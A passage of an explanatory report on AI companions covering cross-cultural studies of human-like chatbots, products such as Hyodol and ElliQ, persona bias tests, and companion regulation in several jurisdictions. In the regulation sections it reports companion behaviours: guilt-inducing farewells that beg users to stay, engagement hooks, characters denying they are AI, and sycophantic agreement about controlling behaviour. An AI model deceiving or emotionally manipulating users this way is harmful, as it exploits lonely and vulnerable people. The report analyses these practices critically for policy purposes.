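Comparing "Mexicans" with "Americans" can look like the kind of generalising about cultures that these tests criticise. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that class, region, generation and migration shape how people express emotion within each country, and say their results are not a template for how AI should treat anyone. Dai and colleagues' test has a related weakness, because it counts the majority's answer as correct and so marks native speakers who feel differently as wrong.

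Members of the same household can disagree about its norms. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, describes a parent who associated freedom with openness and mobility within agreed boundaries, while the youngest daughter remembered the opportunities she had missed because of those boundaries. The two share a nationality, religion and family history, so a companion could not use any of these to tell which of them it was talking to.

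The tests can still reveal mistakes about groups, although the objection is right about how companions should treat individuals. If European Americans express disengaging emotions more strongly on average and six models all produce the opposite pattern, the models are wrong about the group, however much its members differ. The harm would come from instructing a companion to apply the average to individuals, for example by expecting pride from every American.

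Better tests can also avoid part of the problem. Varadarajan and colleagues' fictional users can reject their culture's norms, so a model that applies the same customs to everyone scores lower. However, these users' values are combined at random, while real people's values tend to be related. Tan and colleagues divide their ten regions into 58 groups by features such as ethnicity and religion, and also vary age and gender. These labels are more specific than nationality, but they still classify people by group.

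A companion that chose its advice by nationality would also have to know the user's nationality, which models often guess wrongly, as Zaman and Garimella found with Pakistani users. Such a companion could mistake a Pakistani woman for an American and tell her to set boundaries, even though she had just explained how her family treats her father's wishes.

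## How do companion products fare in different cultures?

Even a companion that follows a culture's norms can fail if people there dislike its persona. Some users may want a machine to seem human while others may find that off-putting, and a persona that suits a grandmother may not suit a divorced man of 60.

### Human-like chatbots in ten countries

Most experiments on human-like AI have used Western volunteers. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants had a short live chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a language of their country, about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew they were talking to software.

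In the first experiment, 1,100 people used the same chatbot and rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. About 76% of participants wanted future AI to be even more human-like.

In a questionnaire, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) or whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%). The questionnaire may therefore have prompted a belief that many people would not have expressed otherwise.

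The second experiment tested whether making the chatbot more human-like changed how people responded to it. It had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries, and varied two things:

- **Design:** The human-like design had a human emoji, a local first name, a casual tone, and replies of uneven length and speed. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style.
- **Sociability:** The sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

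The version that was both human-like and sociable scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version that was neither. Each trait alone had about half that effect. The paper's abstract describes the increase as reliable across all the countries, but the combined version had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The effect was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan, though with only about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect there.

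To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points worth real money. Any points sent to the chatbot tripled, and the chatbot could then return some of them. People sent almost exactly as many points to the most human-like version as to the least. They wrote more messages to the most human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations, but it also wrote more to them, which may have encouraged them.

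Some responses to human-like chatbots seemed to differ by country. In Brazil, a human-like design made people keener to use the chatbot again, more engaged and more inclined to see it as a friend, and they reported more trust in it on a questionnaire. Japanese participants were less keen to reuse a version with the human-like design but no added warmth, trusted it less and were less inclined to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may notice inauthenticity more readily. The chatbot's casual tone is a simpler possible explanation, since Japanese speakers normally use polite forms with strangers.

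The researchers acknowledge that these country results are exploratory. Six countries, three altered versions and six outcomes make 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if the changes had no effect.

### Is the risk the same everywhere?

The experiments are good evidence that human-like design doesn't always make people trust AI more, but much weaker evidence that human-like companions are safe. The chat about food was too short for participants to become attached, and the researchers had told them that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points. Sending it points meant risking them on an apparently selfish partner, which is very different from confiding in a friend. People also wrote more to the human-like version, and many companion apps earn money from longer use.

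All four researchers worked at Google, which sells chatbots, when they did the study. According to the paper, the company had no part in designing the study or deciding to publish it.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about attachment, but all its participants were British. A regulator in Brazil or Japan therefore cannot assume that people there would become attached at the same rate, or that a short experiment that found no effect on trust means they would be safe.

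### Are East Asians more open to AI companions?

Folk, Wu and Heine asked 1,659 people across two studies to imagine socialising with a chatbot. Among the 675 university students in the first study, those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to talking to a human, more than those with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of somebody else forming a bond with a chatbot. The second study found a similar difference between adults in China and Japan and adults in the United States.

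One proposed explanation for East Asians' greater openness to chatbot companionship is that they are more inclined to see human qualities in machines, perhaps because some religious traditions in the region attribute a spirit to objects. Another is that they have had more contact with social chatbots and care robots. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, exposure did not fully explain the difference.

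In *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues looked at what people said unprompted in about a million social media posts. Chinese users tended to discuss conversational AI as a source of enjoyment and were mostly positive, while Americans treated it more as a tool and had mixed feelings.

The live chats complicate this account, because Japanese and South Korean participants, like Americans and Germans, were in the group that found the chatbot less human-like. People may like the idea of a chatbot friend more than the one they talk to. National differences in how people answer surveys could also affect the ratings. The ten countries did not include China because OpenAI's model was not available there, so the experiments cannot show whether Chinese users would have responded differently from Japanese ones. "East Asian" is probably too broad a category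 for a company to design around.

### Xiaoice in China

Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 and made it a separate company in 2020. Its persona was an affectionate, funny 18-year-old girl. Microsoft changed the character as well as the language for other markets, including Japan, where it created a schoolgirl persona called Rinna.

The team that built Xiaoice reported in 2020 that it had reached 660 million users and that conversations averaged 23 turns, a measure they had designed it to maximise over the long term. That average shows that people kept talking, but not that they were less lonely afterwards. For a product of that size, there is little independent evidence about its effects on users.

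In the best-known failure, Tencent removed Xiaoice and another chatbot from its QQ messaging service in 2017 after users shared unpatriotic replies. Xiaoice had reportedly told one user that its "China dream" was to go to America. A companion that operates in China has to satisfy the authorities as well as its users, and the two may want different things. Someone who wants to confide a political worry could find a companion carefully adapted to China less useful than an unadapted one.

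### Hyodol in South Korea

Hyodol, a South Korean AI doll that plays a grandchild, takes its name from the Korean word for duty to one's parents. Local authorities provide it to older people, many of whom live alone. The company says about 14,500 are in use (Arab News, *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*). According to Malay Mail (2026), the designers made the doll depend on its user so that older people would feel needed. One owner, a retired hairdresser who had been through a difficult divorce, said that with Hyodol "I never get hurt".

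Asking for care is also one of the deceptive patterns that Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe in companion apps. Hyodol does this partly for the user's benefit, for example by asking her to hold its hand after she has taken her medicine. This is easier to defend than a plea that directs the user to a gift shop, but she can still feel guilty if she ignores the request.

The largest recent evaluation is encouraging but weak. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 users in areas with little medical care for about six months. The users were 81 years old on average, and 93% lived alone. Average depression scores fell from 6.69 to 5.05 out of 15, and the number at high risk fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

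The study had no control group, and participants also received home care and video interviews about their mental health. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, so better weather may have helped too. Among the 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. That group is too small to rule out a benefit, but the study does not show that the doll helps the people who most need treatment.

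Other studies have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness and depression improved more among those who received the robot. In another study it covers, some groups of Hyodol users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

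#### Who wants a grandchild?

Even within South Korea, a grandchild persona does not suit everyone. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations between a Hyodol upgraded with a language model and 12 people: four older adults, four middle-aged men on low incomes and four adults with disabilities. The older adults treated the doll as family, and one told it "I feel lonely without you." The middle-aged men treated it more as a friend or colleague, saying things like "Let's smoke together". The adults with disabilities wanted an understanding companion and often checked that it had heard them.

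The middle-aged men talked to Hyodol most, and one averaged about 20 exchanges a day. Yet loneliness stayed level or rose for several of them. The researchers suggest that the conversations may have reminded the men of what they lacked, but the men may instead have talked more because their lives were getting worse. The study included only four men and no comparison group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a company should not treat heavy use as proof that a companion is helping.

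Emigration can also change what users need. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave the standard doll to 41 older Korean immigrants in the United States. Six returned it within a week. After four months, 24 of the other 35 chose to keep it.

Many Hyodol users enjoyed hearing Korean songs and affectionate words in their own language, especially as some rarely saw their families. One couple who had trouble talking face to face took Hyodol to the park in the husband's backpack and sat it between them on a bench. The wife said they argued less.

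Those who gave the doll up after four months most often complained about its noise. Four disliked its recorded messages, and two wanted content more relevant to immigrants. One had adored it until the repetition reminded her that it was a robot. Some participants felt guilty that they could not play with it as often as it asked. The doll spoke their language and filled a familiar family role, but its messages included little about the country where they had lived for decades.

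### ElliQ in the United States

ElliQ looks more like a lamp than a child. Intuition Robotics designed its character to appeal to Americans born 65 to 100 years ago, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). ElliQ acts more like a cheerful coach, whereas Hyodol asks an older person for care. ElliQ encourages users to be active and independent, offers games and health reminders, and helps them make video calls.

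In a survey of 173 ElliQ users, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better. But 38% of the people approached did not answer, and those who did were more active users. ElliQ also asked the questions itself. People often answer more kindly when a question is about whoever is asking it, and many users regard ElliQ as a friend.

New York State's Office for the Aging reported an even more striking figure, a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This more likely means that 95% of them reported some improvement than that their loneliness almost disappeared. Neither the survey nor the New York figures had a control group, and some of the researchers worked for Intuition Robotics. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials.

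Some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ started conversations several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots rude, intrusive or patronising. An unrequested reminder that might sound considerate from a grandchild can sound bossy from a machine, especially to someone who values her independence.

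None of these evaluations compared the local character with a different one, so they don't show that Koreans want a grandchild and Americans want a coach. The benefits could come from the reminders, the company or the welfare staff who deliver the device, whatever character it plays. A Korean trial could test this by giving some people Hyodol and others a friendly lamp with the same functions.

### Gender bias in companion personas

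A persona can also introduce stereotypes. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to act as the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They then presented the models with incidents from checklists of abusive and controlling behaviour, such as the user getting upset because dinner was not ready.

In one experiment where models responded by choosing an emotion, the largest Llama 3 model chose anger more often when playing a man, and distress more often when playing a woman or a partner of unstated gender. Across all the models, however, the personas did not consistently make the emotions more stereotypical.

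Another experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model had to decide whether an incident was abusive or controlling, and the user suggested either the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers compared how far these suggestions changed the model's accuracy with and without a persona. Their measure simplifies to:

relative influence = (persona's accuracy gap ÷ accuracy gap without a persona) − 1

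The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy after a correct suggestion minus its accuracy after an incorrect one. A score of zero means the persona made no difference, and a positive score means it made the model easier to sway.

In the Llama 3 models, male personas were the easiest to sway about controlling behaviour and female personas the hardest, although the researchers had expected female personas to be the most compliant. Llama 2 models were generally harder to sway with a persona than without one, but one of them failed to answer almost 90% of the questions about abuse.

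Developers cannot predict a persona's bias from the usual stereotype, so they have to test each one. A companion that agrees that controlling behaviour is fine might encourage a user to control a human partner, but the experiment did not test this. It also used older models with one-line personas, not deployed apps. It counted "abusive" or "controlling" as the right answer every time, even for milder items such as ending a discussion and making the decision alone, where the answer could reasonably depend on context.

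Lee Luda's prejudiced messages and Paradot's skin-tone pricing are more direct evidence of bias in deployed products, though nobody has measured how much they affected users.

### Religion, sexuality and crises

Hyodol is a rare example of a companion adapted to religion. For the Korean American study, the researchers set it to play Bible or Buddhist readings half an hour before bedtime, depending on each user's faith. They did not test whether this made people more likely to keep Hyodol. A wrong guess about someone's faith could annoy or offend them, so asking first seems wise.

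Sexual norms affect privacy as well as conversation. When an app asks a new user which gender he wants to talk to, an answer that would embarrass him in one country could put him in legal danger in another if the records leaked. This risk is plausible, but none of the leaks described earlier is known to have led to a prosecution over such an answer.

The most serious gap in the evidence is how companions respond to crises in languages other than English. A companion might miss an indirect reference to suicide, or give a helpline number for the wrong country. Chorna's comparison of English and Ukrainian replies covered general models, not companion apps. Nobody seems to have published an audit of what the main companion apps tell suicidal users in Korean, Arabic or Hindi.

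Hyodol can involve people nearby because it shares its monitoring data with guardians and local welfare centres. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* tested software that looks for signs of depression in how people use the doll. The software identified most of those at risk but also raised many false alarms. A false alarm is usually a smaller mistake than missing someone in danger, if the welfare centre has enough staff to respond and the user knows who receives the data.

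## What does the law require of companion providers?

California, New York and China now require companion providers to have a plan for users who mention suicide. The laws differ widely on most other points. European law is strongest on data, China's new rules go furthest on emotional manipulation, and the most detailed American rules protect only children.

### Replika and European data protection law

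The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data, and must collect the data for a specific purpose. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Italy's data protection authority has enforced data protection law against Luka Inc., the American company that makes Replika. The authority ordered a block on the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, as Garante privacy announced in *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* (2025). It found that on the date of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka also claimed to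 exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages. The age check it added later still had flaws, so the authority also ordered Luka to comply with the law.

Luka's policy mentioned contract, consent and legal authorisation without saying which applied to what, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Luka appealed, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

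The best-known penalty against a companion company is Italy's fine against Luka, which makes Replika. The fine was for processing data without a proper legal basis and for missing age checks, not for anything Replika said to its users. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* lists the articles that Luka breached, and the GDPR's article on sensitive data is not among them. The Italian authority opened a second inquiry into the training of Replika's model and asked Luka what types of data it used and whether it had anonymised them. The fine therefore doesn't settle whether a provider may train on intimate chats.

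Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific and freely given, and consent to "improving our services" hardly meets that standard. Replika treats training as necessary to provide its service, but in a 2023 case about Meta the EU's Court of Justice held that a contract justifies only the processing that is indispensable to performing it. A companion has to process the hospital worker's message about Dan to reply to it, but it does not seem to need the message to train next year's model. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests", but then it has to weigh them against the worker's.

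Stricter conditions apply to data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. A companion app would usually need the user's explicit consent to use such data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the court ruled that these conditions also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. The hospital worker's "3.4" could therefore count as health data once the software infers what it means. European law already provides some of the "inference protection" that Chesterman wants, although users can hardly enforce it against inferences they never see.

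### What the EU's AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty.

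The provider of an app with "AI companion" in its name could argue that users obviously know they are talking to an AI. That argument is weaker if the app's characters deny being AI, as some did when Phillips asked them in November 2026. The instruction in *AUGUSTUS* never to admit to being an AI would be risky for a product sold in the EU, unless the provider told users some other way.

The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban hardly affects companions, because people mostly use them elsewhere and the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Software that estimates a user's sadness from her typed words falls outside the definition. If the software uses her tone of voice, the provider may have to tell her, and the system may count as high-risk. The Commission proposed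 postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest.

Two other bans, in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, matter more. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms, which make up most of this market, face the lower of the two. No regulator seems to have used either ban against a companion app.

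### Would a guilt-inducing farewell break the AI Act?

A companion that answers "goodnight" with "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break the first ban only if the reply met several conditions.

Under the Act, the technique must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A companion's claim to need the user is deceptive if the software has no such need. But a company could say that the model produced the line without anyone planning it, and the word "purposefully" gives some support to that defence. The defence would be much weaker if the company had audited its app, found such claims and kept them. The company need not have intended the result, since the Act covers systems with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour.

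The plea must also appreciably impair the user's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, begging delayed people by about 26 seconds but mostly did not seem to change their minds.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. But 26 seconds a night adds up to less than three hours a year, and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial detected no effect of warmth on depression or anxiety. An ordinary guilt-inducing farewell is therefore probably legal under the Act.

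A companion would come much closer to breaching the bans if it threatened suicide when a user who loves it tried to end the relationship, because severe distress is a likely result. Quarrels that a user can end only by paying might cause significant financial harm if they were repeated for months. The second ban could apply if the user were 14, but its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. A lawyer would have to argue that a lonely person's isolation is a "specific social situation" and also show significant harm.

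The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has applied since 2007, sets a lower threshold than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers into transactional decisions they would not otherwise make. Commission guidance from 2021 treats the decision to keep using an online service as transactional, which could cover staying in a chat. The "one more thing" hook seems more likely to breach this directive than the AI Act, because it misleads people into staying.

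### California's first companion law

California's SB 243 covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that the status of general-purpose chatbots may depend on subjective questions, such as when repeated contact becomes "sustained".

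SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human, the provider must say clearly that it is not. The provider must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the provider knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

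Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law does not restrict what providers do with conversations or stop companions from begging adults to stay. This is odd, because the California Legislature's bill analysis *SB 243* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". According to another of the Legislature's analyses, an earlier version would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Replika's daily rewards would have been an obvious target of that ban, but the final text contains neither provision.

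### Adam's Law

A second California law, SB 1119, is much more specific, but it protects only children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

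Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text, which requires these default settings for users under 18:

- The companion does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with a limited exception for those aged 16 and over.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change the defaults. Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively, or asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This list closely resembles what researchers found in the apps. A prosecutor need not show that a companion's plea to stay caused significant harm, as the EU's ban would require, but the provider can argue that its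 precautions were reasonable.

SB 1119 defines a dark pattern as a design choice with "the substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. Like the definition Rauh and colleagues used in their audit, this one does not depend on the designer's intent. But the clause applies only to the safety features and controls that the law requires, so it does not cover a slot machine elsewhere in the app.

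Providers may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says to target advertising. They may still show advertisements based on an interest in goods that the child mentions during the same session, as long as they do not build a profile from it. They may use the child's information for other purposes only when necessary for the service, for safety or for legal reasons. These rules come too late to affect the bankruptcy sale of Character.AI.

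Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but only for breaches of the rules on safety and the companion's behaviour. If a company sold a child's conversations, the family would have to rely on a prosecutor or another law.

When a provider faces a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that providers will have to alert parents, but the law doesn't require this if they use the crisis line option. A provider must also try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

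The law has at least three weak points. One is a possible gap in protection for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and the new duties begin in July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and nothing in the text seems to preserve the old duties until July. Unless another law applies, minors could lose the three-hour reminders and the safeguard against sexual content for those six months.

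The law also requires independent audits by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. All companion apps together were expected to earn far less than that on mobile in 2025, so the audits will mostly cover large general assistants. Small companion firms still have to assess the risks themselves.

The law also depends on knowing which users are children. Providers can use age signals from the phone's operating system or app store, or give every user most of the children's protections. A provider that bans children avoids most of the duties, which may suit apps that sell romance. But if its age checks are poor, the children who get in will use a product designed for adults.

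### Other American rules

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, and protects adults as well as children. It covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Providers must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Like SB 243, the law does not limit how providers use intimate data.

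Utah has gone further on privacy, but only for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025 it has restricted the sale and sharing of what users tell them. Washington State's HB 2225, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, includes a ban on manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors.

No federal statute specifically regulates AI companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal data. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The inquiry is a study and cannot itself produce a fine, but the agency can use what it learns to bring cases under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

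State attorneys general have moved faster by using broader laws. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Phillips, both states allege that the companies in effect experimented on the public. These cases can cover adults and past conduct, which SB 1119 cannot, but a court must decide, after the harm has happened, what was unfair.

### China's rules on human-like services

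China's rules are the broadest. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

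Providers may not use excessive flattery to make users dependent, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them after every two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, but adults may, so a Chinese version of Hyodol could play a grandchild to an 81-year-old woman.

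According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules, a provider must also stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. It must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. The "one more thing" hook would seem to break this rule even if it did no harm. People could still dispute what counts as a request, since "I should really get some sleep" is less clear than "log out".

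A provider needs a user's explicit consent to share their conversations with anyone else, and separate consent to train models on sensitive information in them, unless another law provides otherwise. Users can copy and delete their chat histories. But they must register and supply details such as their age and an emergency contact, whom the provider must alert if the user's life is in danger. Someone who confides in a companion because nobody in their family would understand may not welcome that.

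The largest fine under China's companion rules is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and the top range applies only where someone's life or health has been harmed. Other Chinese laws may impose larger fines. An order to shut down the service is a more serious threat to a large company. App stores must also check that apps have completed their safety assessments, so a provider that skips the assessment could lose its customers.

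#### How companies responded

Some of China's largest AI apps removed their user-made characters. Tencent withdrew such a feature from Yuanbao in June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Doubao gave users until 15 October to view their data. Qwen switched off its human-like characters on 10 July, five days before users gained the legal right to copy their conversations.

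The rules did not require this, since adults may still have companions. The companies may have decided that checking huge numbers of user-created characters would cost more than the feature was worth. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some users suspect the government's real aim is to raise the birth rate. The reasons given in the rules include national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, but not raising the birth rate.

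Chinese specialists disagree about the rules too. In *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Economic Information Daily quotes Chen Liang, a law school dean, who expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. Dong and Wang argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the key concepts are poorly defined and that the rules should consider users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. That would help a depressed 40-year-old, whom age-based rules overlook, but it would also give providers a reason to assess everyone's mental health.

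### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically about AI companions. Its version of the GDPR imposes data duties similar to the EU's, and consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices. Since April 2025, companies that break this consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

The Online Safety Act covers companion apps that let users share characters with one another, such as Character.AI, because those characters count as user-generated content. Providers of these apps must deal with illegal material and protect children. A private chat with a single companion can fall outside the Act if the app doesn't offer character sharing, web search or pornography. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would do little about manipulation, such as a companion pressing a user to stay when they say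 goodbye, because that is not illegal content.

### Should the rules for adults be stricter?

The case for stricter rules is that most of the behaviour described in the audits remains lawful towards adults in the United States, and may be lawful in Europe unless someone can prove its effects. From July 2027, a companion in California should not tell users under 18 that they must buy it a gift to keep the relationship going, but it can still say this to adults. The farewell experiments suggest that competition is unlikely to fix this.

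However, adults are entitled to choose relationships that others find foolish. Many know they are talking to an AI, and some feel less lonely for a while. China's experience shows that companies may respond to demanding rules by withdrawing their products, so people lose companions that regulators never meant to ban. Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, in October 2025 because he thought it could lead to a total ban for minors.

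Vague rules also give officials a lot of discretion. The same Chinese measures that protect users from manipulation forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so a companion that let its user complain freely about politics could break them. In the United States, companies can argue that rules about what a chatbot says restrict free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Setzer case declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage, but the ruling did not settle the question.

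The freedom argument is strong against banning romance or limiting how long an adult may talk, but much weaker against rules on logging out, pricing and data. An adult who wants a jealous AI boyfriend can still have one even if the app must let her log out the first time she asks, show the price before a quarrel starts and not sell her messages. Those rules protect her choice, and they are easier to enforce than a ban on "excessive" flattery because an inspector can check them without deciding how much affection is too much.

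### Does any law require cultural competence?

None of these laws requires a companion to recognise and respond suitably to a user's cultural norms, though a few touch on the subject. SB 1119 makes providers assess the risk of unlawful discrimination against children, which could cover a companion that insults a child's ethnicity but not one that gives her poor advice about her father. The EU's AI Act encourages voluntary codes on inclusive design. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a Pakistani user whom an app has recorded as American could demand a correction if she discovered the error.

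China's rules call for diverse training data and encourage companions for older people. But they also require providers to follow official values, which reflect what the state approves of rather than what a particular user needs.

A general duty of cultural competence would be hard to write well. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a suitable answer to the woman with the job offer, and companies might comply by sorting users by nationality, which would encourage stereotyping and more data collection. A narrower duty would be more workable. If a company sells a companion in Ukrainian or Hindi, the law could require its crisis protocol, AI notice and cancellation steps to work in that language. SB 243 and SB 1119 require crisis referrals but don't specify which languages the referrals must work in.

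| Law | Applies from | Privacy | Manipulation | Cultural competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | May 2018 | Yes | Only through its rules on data | No, but data must be accurate |
| EU: AI Act | Bans from February 2025, AI notice from August 2026 | Very little | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Voluntary codes only |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | No | Yes, if it affects a consumer's decision | No |
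| California: SB 243 | January 2026 | No | AI notice, and break reminders for minors | No |
| California: SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Children only | Children only | No, but covers unlawful discrimination |
| New York: companion law | November 2025 | No | AI notice only | No |
| China: rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Yes | Yes, for all ages | No |
| UK: data and consumer law | Various dates | Yes | Yes, if it affects a consumer's decision | No, but data must be accurate |
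| UK: Online Safety Act | Main duties from 2025 | Very little | Very little | No |

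## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A law can require a provider to delete a chat or tell a user that her companion is software, but the design determines whether the deletion is complete and whether the notice has any effect.

### Deletion, memory and processing on the phone

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, audited 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security control. They then asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support how some of these controls would affect their willingness to confide. The option to delete data increased willingness more than processing on the phone or opting out of training, which participants found harder to understand. It had the largest effect of the controls tested, though many participants doubted that deletion would remove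 everything.

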